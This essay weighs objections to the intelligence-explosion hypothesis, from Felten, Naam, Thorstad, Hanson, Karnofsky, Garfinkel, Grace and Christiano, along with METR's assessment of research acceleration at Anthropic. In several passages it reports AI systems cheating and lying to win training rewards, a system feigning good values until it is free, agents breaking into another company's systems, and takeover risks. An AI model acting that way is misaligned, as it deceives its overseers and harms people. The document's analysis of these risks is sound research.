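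Other feedback loops could make up for a weak one in software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also account for how research in one industry helps another and how a richer economy can pay for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and the two likelier loops depend on physical industry, where Thorstad's point about mines and factories is strongest.

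### Explosions that stop

Felten was right that machine intelligence will not become infinite, and Ord gives a more precise reason. AI systems improve in cycles, and infinite growth in a finite time would require infinitely many of them, so the time per cycle would have to shrink quickly towards zero. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because designing and training a new model will always take some minimum time.

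But growth can be explosive without being infinite. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of current ability, which is the *k* = 2 law in separate steps. Ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If every cycle takes six months, this growth takes two and a half years. Ord himself describes a milder course, in which AI speeds up the cycles until they can get no shorter, and progress continues for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate and then levels off.

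Thorstad's physical limits and the growing difficulty of research fit this picture. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also concludes that increasing difficulty can end a period of self-amplifying progress. But a limit matters to the dispute only if it is close. Thorstad compares AI with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 and may level off at around 11 billion, but this is reassuring only if AI would also level off after growing about sevenfold. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden rightly treat the distance to the limits of software as an assumption, since we can't infer from physics that the limit is near the human level.

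It is also unclear what a large but finite improvement would do. Felten observed that computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence, which is a useful warning that a large numerical improvement may not have a large effect. But computers did not design their own successors in those decades, and a thousandfold increase in the number of capable researchers could matter more than the same increase in transistors.

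Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still bring dangerous changes in a short time. The weak version therefore survives Thorstad's objections to rapid growth, but he thinks a slower takeoff leaves believers with more to prove. Rivals would have time to catch up, people would have time to respond, and believers would have to show how less powerful machines could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future.

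### What their training contributed

Felten wrote that he had studied complexity theory "more deeply than most humans" and found diminishing returns in machine design very plausible. Complexity theory studies how much more one can achieve with more computing. His training shows in how he turned a vague doubt into a formula that others could examine. But he cited no theorem about designing machines, and his evidence was a graph of chess ratings that anyone could have used. His opinion is worth something as an expert's guess, but much less than a result from complexity theory.

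Specialists already knew the objection. The AI researcher Toby Walsh had made it in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he also argued that getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving. Deep learning systems had learned to recognise speech, but people still had to design the improvements to deep learning. Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), and a few months after Felten's posts the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) listed both diminishing returns and the problem of measurement among known counter-arguments. Part of the answer dates from 1985, when, as Ord notes, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled AI researchers speeding up Moore's Law. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so computers become infinitely fast after four years. This assumes that each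 doubling needs the same amount of research, which the history of chips contradicts.

Thorstad added more that was new than Felten did. His habits as a philosopher helped him separate kinds of growth that others had conflated, and notice when Chalmers's example switched from intelligence to design ability. He was able to correct Bostrom because he had read economists on the history of chips. The same economists' law also provides the best reply to Thorstad, but applying it to AI requires measuring how λ compares with β in AI research, which neither he nor Felten tried to do.

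## Ramez Naam's two critiques: putting numbers on the feedback loop

Felten and Thorstad left open how strong the feedback is in AI research itself. Ramez Naam, the technologist who compared AI's scores on METR's test with its results inside companies, has addressed the question twice. In 2014 he relied on an analogy with chemistry, but by September 2026 AI companies had published enough about their own research for him to use data. Naam also writes science fiction and has taught at Singularity University. He fully expects that people can build digital minds, and doubts only that such minds would rapidly improve themselves far beyond us.

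### The analogy with protein folding

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam answered the novelist Vernor Vinge, who expected machines to design smarter machines in ever shorter times. Naam objected that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Computing power per dollar had grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but chemists still struggled to predict how proteins fold or how drugs behave in the body. Even their fastest approximate methods took four times as long when a problem doubled in size.

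Suppose designing minds is similar, so that twice the intelligence takes four times the work. A team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI can do twice as much work as the team, so its successor reaches 2.83, a gain of about 40%. The next reaches 3.36, a gain of 19%, and the series levels off at 4, which is only double the first AI. (Naam originally wrote that the first successor would be just 70% as intelligent as its designer, but that follows only if the team could build nothing cleverer than itself.)

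The ceiling depends on assuming that each AI designs its successor from scratch in the same amount of time. If each one kept its predecessor's design and only had to improve it, intelligence would go from 2 to 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8, then keep rising by a little under 2 each round. This is roughly linear progress, with neither an explosion nor a ceiling. Naam's other example doesn't fit his ceiling either. Intel uses its chips to design better ones, and their capacity kept doubling at a roughly constant rate, though chip companies also kept adding researchers.

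Naam also expected little work on strong AI, because he thought nobody would want a car with its own opinions. He correctly predicted that people would prefer an AI secretary that only seems sentient. But he was wrong about the incentives, since companies have spent enormous sums on general-purpose AI without needing it to be sentient.

### Hertling, Gwern and AlphaFold

William Hertling, another science-fiction writer, agreed with Naam that there would be no sudden takeoff. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) added that the need to test improvements would slow an AI's progress. If an AI has 1,000 ideas and each takes 12 hours to train and test, testing them one at a time takes 1.4 years, and an AI that needs 10,000 computers can't easily run many tests at once. But Hertling expected Moore's Law to reduce those 10,000 computers to 100 in ten years and to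 one in twenty. People could then copy the AI everywhere, as they had copied the best chess programs, and a civilisation of such minds could be beyond human control even without a sudden takeoff.

A longer reply, Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, disputes the use of complexity theory. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern finding the perfect answer in the worst case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famously hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the best possible. People can also change the problem, for instance by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots don't need good vision. Gwern adds that a capable AI could obtain more computers, whereas Naam's calculation mostly held them fixed.

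Protein folding later became an example for Gwern's side, because it showed that a problem can be intractable in theory and still have a good shortcut. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, rather than calculating the behaviour of every electron.

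That defeats the example but not the general point, because AlphaFold does not show that AI research has similar shortcuts, or that each one makes the next easier to find. Naam needed only the effort per improvement to rise steeply. Neither complexity theory nor Gwern's examples can settle whether it does, so the question required measurement.

### What Naam found inside the AI companies

Naam's second essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), appeared on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

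People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that helps programmers to AI that makes itself superintelligent, so Naam divides it into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. Types 2 to 4 involve increasing autonomy, but returns still diminish, so AI could do all of its own research without causing an intelligence explosion. In Type 5, returns accelerate and lead to superintelligence. Naam thinks Types 1 and 2 have arrived, since strong models already train and improve smaller ones, and he expects full autonomy eventually. But he doubts that Type 5 will follow without a major conceptual breakthrough.

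Naam's evidence on autonomy comes mostly from OpenAI. He reports that, without human help, its models succeeded 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. If a project required 20 of the shorter tasks to all succeed, and failures were independent, AI would complete it only 5% of the time. According to Anthropic's figures, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

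Naam uses general benchmark scores to extrapolate an 80% time horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times OpenAI's figure of about 15 minutes. The AI 2027 scenario had forecast 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times OpenAI's figure. Naam concedes that the tasks differ, but he thinks a gap this large should make people wary of benchmarks.

This is good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme alone, but weaker evidence that it contributes little. Suppose a researcher's eight-hour day consists of 32 tasks of 15 minutes each, and AI gets 80% of them right. If checking each answer takes three minutes, and the researcher redoes the failures, the day's work takes a little over three hours. The researcher is 2.5 times as fast, even though the AI can't be trusted with tasks that take longer than 15 minutes.

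The rest of Naam's case is about diminishing returns. He argues that keeping up the present pace of progress takes exponentially more money and computing power, that ideas get harder to find, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

### How strong the loop has to be

For the strength of the loop, Naam links to a model by nine economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the loop into three links:

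- More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so they need less computing to reach a given ability.
- More efficient algorithms make AI more capable.
- More capable AI adds to research effort.

The strength of each link is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. If the three strengths multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates even when companies add no staff or chips, but if the product is less than 1, progress slows unless people keep adding resources.

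Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. Raising it by one point takes algorithms about 15% more efficient. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each been roughly tripling every year, so the model assumes that 15% more efficiency requires 15% more effort. For the loop to sustain itself, each new point must therefore add at least 15% to research effort.

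They estimate how much each point has added to productivity by comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a compounding gain of 9% per point.

By that calculation the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger, not 5 to 10 times. But Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. The table shows the result of replacing it with the range from METR's survey of technical workers and keeping everything else the same.

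| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 2 times (top of METR's survey range) | 4.4% | 3.5 times |
| 1.4 times (bottom of METR's survey range) | 2.1% | 7 times |

In this model, Naam's 5 to 10 corresponds to productivity rising by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. That is a reasonable guess, especially since people's time is only one input to research, but it is not a measurement. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that such results were of little use for judging the risk. The most important number in the calculation therefore comes from a particularly unreliable source.

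Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the first doubling of productivity took 12 of those points and the second took only four, the last four points would each have raised productivity by more than 15%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, although they don't know how fast.

The result is nearly as sensitive to the return on research effort. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of one stage of training. A 2026 estimate for the whole process is tenfold. With that figure, each point would need to add only about 7%, and the staff's estimate of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may be growing faster than the model assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in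 six months. If effort is rising faster and efficiency isn't, the return on effort is lower and the loop is weaker.

The link from efficiency to capability is better measured, but it may depend on scale. Some new algorithms help only very large models, so AI could discover them faster than companies could build the computers to use them.

A note for METR (2026) by two of the researchers behind the paper calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Naam's conclusion that the loop is too weak matches the model's central estimate. His factor of 5 to 10 is much less certain, because defensible inputs give anything from a loop seven times too weak to one already strong enough.

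### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given it access to internal data for the assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says METR wouldn't be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times.

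METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Noah Smith points out in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that this index and much of the other data are not public. A company's internal tests may also reflect what it has been trying hardest to improve.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Ruling out training compute is useful, but a company can also speed up by hiring people, running more experiments or finding a better method by luck. The 80% estimate therefore depends on METR's judgement of how much those other causes contributed.

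Outsiders can't check that judgement properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic did have a motive to appear to be accelerating, but METR had a record of criticising the company's evidence. In the same May review, METR complained that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself. The redactions are a better reason for caution than the share sale, because readers must take the key step on trust whatever METR's motives.

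### Whether a doubled pace contradicts Naam

At least for Anthropic, METR's estimate contradicts Naam's observation that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but not his conclusion that the loop is too weak to run away. Suppose the loop has half the strength it needs to run away. Every 1% of progress from other causes then brings another 0.5%, which brings another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but it doesn't explode, because each gain is smaller than the one before.

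More generally, let *s* be the strength of the loop, with 1 as the point at which it sustains itself. If staff and computing keep growing at steady rates, it follows from Cunningham and colleagues' model that capability eventually grows faster by this factor:

1 / (1 − *s*)

The next table applies the formula to METR's range, assuming that AI caused 80% of the extra speed in each case.

| Pace compared with before | Part due to AI | Strength of the loop (*s*) | How much stronger it must be |
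|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

If Naam's factor of 5 to 10 were right, feedback would raise the pace by only 11% to 25%, which is compatible with METR's lowest figure but not its central one. If the central figure is right, Naam probably underestimates AI's contribution, though a loop of 0.44 is still less than half as strong as an explosion requires.

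This calculation assumes that the loop has reached a steady state, which is doubtful because useful coding agents are so new. The doubled pace might be a one-off gain. For example, OpenAI can't keep multiplying the share of its research computing that goes to coding models by 100, because a share can't exceed 100%. Progress can also come in spurts when AI improves one part of the process. If the code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, perfecting it doubles the speed of that part once, and further work on the code can't add more. In either case, the true loop could be as weak as Naam thinks.

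The doubled pace could equally be the early stage of a loop that is already above 1. A single measurement of speed can't distinguish these possibilities. One would need to know whether each new model raises the pace again when staff and computing grow no faster than before.

Even a loop above 1 might not produce AI++. METR looked at well-specified tasks, such as software and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate at these than at work where success is hard to check. If improving algorithms mostly takes abilities that are easy to check, the loop could run for a while without making AI much better at everything else.

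### Many copies, and later replies

Between the September essay and METR's report, Naam took up the objection that companies could run millions of AI researchers at once. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that extra agents speed up work but help much less with harder problems, and that their benefit may stop growing altogether. Naam compares experimental results with the assumptions in models that predict an intelligence explosion, first for 100 agents and then for a billion. For a billion agents, the models assume gains orders of magnitude larger than the experiments suggest.

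The comparison at 100 agents is a fair challenge to those models. The comparison at a billion extends the experimental curve ten-million-fold, and Naam says that the data are thin and the curve may change. He was writing soon after OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, reportedly with a large swarm of agents. That success shows that a swarm can sometimes solve a very hard problem, but it doesn't establish how fast returns diminish.

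The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a conclusion close to Naam's with a different argument. According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their version of the objection can hold even if progress has accelerated, so METR's report weakens it less.

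The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, takes the opposite view. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields people can check the answers and AI can practise thousands of times. In mathematics, he says, it took AI about three years to go from failing at simple sums to solving a famous problem. He also says that AI works about ten times as fast as a person and never stops, so each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week. But unlike mathematicians, these researchers would often have to wait for experiments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls many of the sceptics' objections compelling and agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

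Smith doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He argues that steady progress will make AI superhuman at most things within a fairly small number of years, and that if an explosion is possible, halving the pace would only delay it from, say, 2032 to 2037. That seems too dismissive of a five-year delay, which is longer than the period between ChatGPT's release and Smith's essay.

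## Do insiders produce the most serious objections?

Naam, Thorstad and Felten all wrote from outside the group that had spent years on the takeoff argument. Some in that group think outsiders have contributed little and that the best objections come from insiders. That opinion goes back at least to 2018, when Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, spoke at a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good).

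Garfinkel (2018), in the talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, said that the written case for fearing an AI catastrophe consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. Many people had dismissed it, but hardly any sceptical experts had gone through it point by point to show where it went wrong. Krueger, commenting on the talk, was blunter: "We have no good critics." Krueger knew of nobody who was both qualified to refute the arguments and seriously trying to. Critics in machine learning, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought the arguments so obviously mistaken that they saw no point in going into detail.

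Others on the forum suggested names. One commenter nominated Sarah Constantin, whose essay on trends in AI performance had led the commenter to expect advanced AI later. Krueger replied that later dates wouldn't change the picture much, and asked for a critic who could explain why AI risk "isn't the most important thing in the world". The commenter knew of none, and thought the best internal criticism came from people like Christiano, who roughly accepted Bostrom's arguments but disagreed about many of the details.

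Krueger's test is hard to pass. A critic could show that a fast takeoff is half as likely as specialists believe and still fail, because half of a large extinction risk might still be the world's most important problem. Ranking the world's problems also depends on ethics, not just on facts about machines. So someone can have a serious objection to premise 3 (the step from AI+ to AI++) without being a good critic in Krueger's sense.

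### Hanson: one project or many

Hanson's 2008 debate with Yudkowsky was largely about whether an intelligence explosion would be local. Yudkowsky thought a single project could improve its AI quickly enough to leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected useful discoveries to spread between projects, so many AI systems would improve together and none could take over alone. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes one of his reasons, that theories for improving a mind usually help with only a narrow range of abilities. A single insight is therefore unlikely to put one project far ahead. The same list quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who suggested that humans overtook other species partly because species share almost no information, whereas people share a great deal.

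The list replies that engineers can't install an AI's algorithms in their own brains, and that a self-improving AI might keep its discoveries secret. The point about brains is a good answer to anyone who hopes people will keep pace with machines, but it doesn't answer Hanson, because a rival company can install a copied algorithm in its own machines.

One commenter who replied to Krueger said it was difficult to learn much from the disagreement with Hanson, because Hanson would be happy with outcomes that the commenter found horrifying. Krueger was unconvinced that the urgency of AI risk depended on a sudden takeoff, and argued that an AI could improve gradually in isolation and already be superintelligent when it escaped.

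Recent worries about security give Hanson some support. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that if a company built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. If so, progress will be hard to keep local, as Hanson thought. But this is less comforting than it sounded in 2008, because a company that can't keep its discoveries to itself can't safely pause to deal with a problem.

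### Karnofsky: tools instead of agents

Holden Karnofsky was running GiveWell, a charity evaluator, when he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in 2012. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the institute, so he had a professional reason to study its arguments. He read most of Yudkowsky's essays on the subject and talked at length with supporters, some of whom had dismissed objections like his as laymen's misunderstandings.

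Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and shows the user the result, while an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route that the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky observed that nearly all software could run as a tool, and he expected advanced AI to do the same. People could then use a very intelligent tool to help work out how to make agents safe.

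Yudkowsky answered that calling a system a tool doesn't make its design much easier to get right. A systems administrator replied in the comments that when one of their programs answered a question reliably, they gave it the power to act on the answer, often unattended, to save themselves work. AI companies have since done much the same, and the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 did not need a person to approve each step. The objection failed as a forecast of what people would build, but it has held up better as advice, since Karnofsky had also written that the way to deal with reckless developers was to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

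Another of Karnofsky's objections made AI look more dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built an AI with a goal it believed to be safe, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also doubted that AI would leap suddenly to general intelligence, and thought nobody had publicly made the case that it would.

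The critique had visible results. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing, and he and Yudkowsky had both published responses by September 2012. Some of the improvements Muehlhauser listed had begun the year before, so the critique did not cause all of them. Karnofsky, whose doubts some supporters had put down to ignorance, later changed his mind about the danger and wrote the essays that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended to the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics.

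### Garfinkel and Grace: gaps in the case for danger

Garfinkel himself objected mainly to a standard disaster story in which a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else in the world. Researchers then give it a simple goal, which it pursues in a way they never intended. In the usual toy example, a factory owner asks for as many paperclips as possible and the AI turns all the world's resources into paperclips.

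Garfinkel doubted that such sudden jumps were likely. He also pointed out that machine learning researchers usually give a system feedback about its goal while it is still becoming capable, rather than afterwards. He saw no clear reason why human preferences should be especially hard for a machine to learn. People can't precisely describe how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter either, but AI systems had learned to do both.

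In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel also objected to the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Some people argue that an advanced AI would probably seize resources because most possible goals would lead it to do so. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If a plane has 100 windows, only one of about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations has them all shut, but that is how airliners fly. Predicting a design requires looking at the process that produces it, because counting the possibilities is a poor guide.

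The case for danger has since moved in the direction that Garfinkel recommended, from counting possible goals to examining the process that produces them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, bases much of his argument on how companies train AI. Training rewards high scores, so AI systems come to pursue them, and they increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. It is hard to tell whether Garfinkel's criticism caused the change, because the systems that behave this way did not exist when he made it.

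He also expected gradual progress to reveal safety problems through small failures before they could cause large ones. That looks right so far. Christiano thinks the 2026 break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would have, although the agents did not see people as obstacles or try to seize full control. Garfinkel hoped such early warnings would help institutions prepare, but Christiano doubts that companies' risk assessments are mature enough to detect when things start to go badly wrong.

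Grace (2022) went through the argument more systematically in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. As Grace sets it out, the argument is that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and systems with bad goals will probably end up in control of the future.

On goals, Grace objects that a machine can tend to bring something about without taking every opportunity to do so. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees. A thermostat that took every opportunity to control the temperature might open the windows, upgrade the house and eventually build a mining empire. Instrumental convergence threatens people only if AI is like the second thermostat, and customers may prefer something closer to the first. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen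 ways.

In discussing whether an AI's goals would be bad, Grace disputes Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but an AI system trained on photographs almost never does. If AI learns values as it learns faces, it will probably make small errors throughout rather than lose one value completely. Grace admits an important exception, since a system that understood its situation could pretend to have the right values until it was free to pursue quite different ones.

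Grace also described what the world would look like if each gap mattered, which makes the objections easier to check. If there were little pressure towards goal-directed AI, most demand would be for systems that turn an input into an output, as image generators do, without trying to change anything in the world. The market no longer looks like this, since the leading companies have put great effort into agents. But an agent can do a job for a customer without seeking control of everything. Grace's objection is still open on this point, because nobody has measured how single-minded a system would have to be to cause a catastrophe.

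### Christiano: a gradual takeoff that may come soon

In 2018 Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it doubled in any single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year. Yudkowsky expected no intermediate stage, and described a future in which growth stays at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies.

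Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so someone will probably build the worse version first. Because a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have nearly as large an effect, he expected the world to change a great deal before the most powerful systems arrive. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

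The best counterargument he knew was that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees after a fairly small change in the brain. He answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies will try to make their AI systems useful at every stage.

He was objecting to suddenness, but a gradual takeoff can still be fast and dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but which nobody should ski down. In Tom Davidson's model, which the essay discusses, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes far more capable than people within another year.

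By November 2026 Christiano was much more alarmed. He told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of an AI takeover during that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed. In his lectures he called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if people built AI by the fastest and easiest route. If those odds also applied to a superintelligence built within the year, the year's risk would be about 17% (half of one in three), which is consistent with what he told Patel.

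*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes his reasons. He said his most obvious past mistake was expecting AI to move far more slowly than it had. He had then changed his mind further because of AI's recent performance in mathematics and computer science, and METR's recent finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if AI research went the same way, though he accepted that it is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power.

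These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the slow takeoff he described in 2018. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and soon doubled the world economy within a year, the economy would not have first doubled over a four-year period, so the takeoff would be fast by his definition. He could still be right if superintelligence took years to affect output, or if developers slowed down.

The evidence so far supports half of his argument. Weaker systems did come first, and some have already caused the milder kind of trouble one would expect. But they have so far affected world output much less than he predicted, perhaps because AI's abilities are still so uneven.

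Other specialists have also moved their forecasts earlier. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that can do all the work of AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR's report. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea that AI could overthrow a government within six months an outlier even among people who fear a takeover.

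The views of engaged sceptics and believers can now be fairly close. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) expected an argument between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, who expects full automation to take until about 2040. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needs a plan either way.

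### Ten objections compared

The table sets these objections beside others from inside and outside the group.

| Objection | Early clear statement | Author's view, then and later | Response from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines need training in each field, and their growth will reach limits | Jeff Hawkins, in a magazine, before 2012 | Sceptical | Replies of a sentence or two |
| Discoveries spread, so no project will take over alone | Robin Hanson, 2008 | Sceptical; later wrote "I Still Don't Get Foom" | A long debate that left Yudkowsky unconvinced |
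| People can build tools instead of agents | Holden Karnofsky, 2012 | A critic who later accepted the danger | The institute published replies and promised clearer arguments |
| Minds get harder to improve as they get better | Naam, 2014 | Still sceptical in 2026, but expects rapid progress | Detailed replies, no clear change |
| Minds depend on their surroundings, and bottlenecks slow progress | François Chollet, 2017 | Denied that intelligence is general; later argued that it has an upper limit | A detailed reply, no clear change |
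| Better AI may bring only linear gains in AI design | Ed Felten, 2018 | Sceptical | Some replies, no clear change |
| Weaker AI will transform the world first | Paul Christiano, 2018 | Expected a slow takeoff; now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Others argued in his terms and modelled gradual takeoffs |
| The classic disaster stories don't match how people train AI | Garfinkel, 2018 | Supported work on AI safety in 2018 and 2020 | Krueger called for a clearer and stronger case |
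| Useful AI need not be single-minded, and small errors in its values may be harmless | Grace, 2022 | Thought that some of the gaps might be fillable | No clear change |
| Research gets harder, so an explosion needs strong evidence | David Thorstad, 2024 | Sceptical | Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defended a weaker version of the hypothesis |

Hawkins, Karnofsky, Naam, Chollet, Felten and Thorstad were outside the group when they made their objections, so outsiders account for six of the ten. But Karnofsky had read most of the institute's arguments, Thorstad had studied the main defences closely, and Naam has followed the subject for at least 12 years. If their work makes them insiders, insiders account for seven of the ten. That would make the claim about insiders almost true by definition, because anyone who studies the argument long enough to write a serious objection would count as an insider.

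Classifying people by their current beliefs would distort the comparison further. Karnofsky would appear as a believer, and his objection, which drew the clearest response from the institute, would no longer count as an outsider's.

The two groups also tended to attack different claims. Five of the six outsiders questioned how far or how fast machines could improve themselves, the subject of premise 3. Garfinkel and Grace concentrated on whether powerful AI would be dangerous, and Hanson and Christiano on whether one project would pull ahead suddenly. So the claim that insiders produce the most serious objections is fairly plausible for the case for danger, where insiders did much of the relevant writing. It is much less plausible for premise 3, since Thorstad's correction of Bostrom's history of computer chips and Naam's use of data from AI companies are among the most concrete objections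 to that premise.

How much specialists changed in response to an objection is only a rough guide to its quality, because people respond more readily to colleagues who share their vocabulary. This measure also favours objections that amend an argument over those that reject it. A critic who broadly accepts an argument will usually propose a different route to the same conclusion, as Christiano did. Someone who came to think the whole argument was wrong would have less reason to stay in the field, so their objection might never count as internal criticism.

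The kind of writing an objection comes from also matters. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list begun in 2011, quotes 17 objections, eight of them from one magazine feature in which technologists gave their opinions of the singularity. One technologist said that if a singularity were possible "we would have seen it by now", and the entire reply in the list was "Not true." A commenter boldly declared that their own criticisms were better than the technologists'. Another replied that this was not a bold claim, given the arguments on the page, and the list's compiler agreed.

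Those quotations look weak beside the essays by Hanson and Grace on the same list, but they are only a few sentences for a magazine, and Hanson and Grace had room to develop their arguments. Essays by outsiders, such as Thorstad's or Karnofsky's, compare much better with theirs.

Some of the quotations were also better than they looked. Hawkins said that machines designing machines "might accelerate the rate of improvements for a while" before they reached a limit. Ord reached a similar conclusion in 2026 after careful analysis. But Hawkins's remark did not include the reasoning anyone would have needed to check it or estimate how far away the limit was.

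### What a shortage of good critics would show

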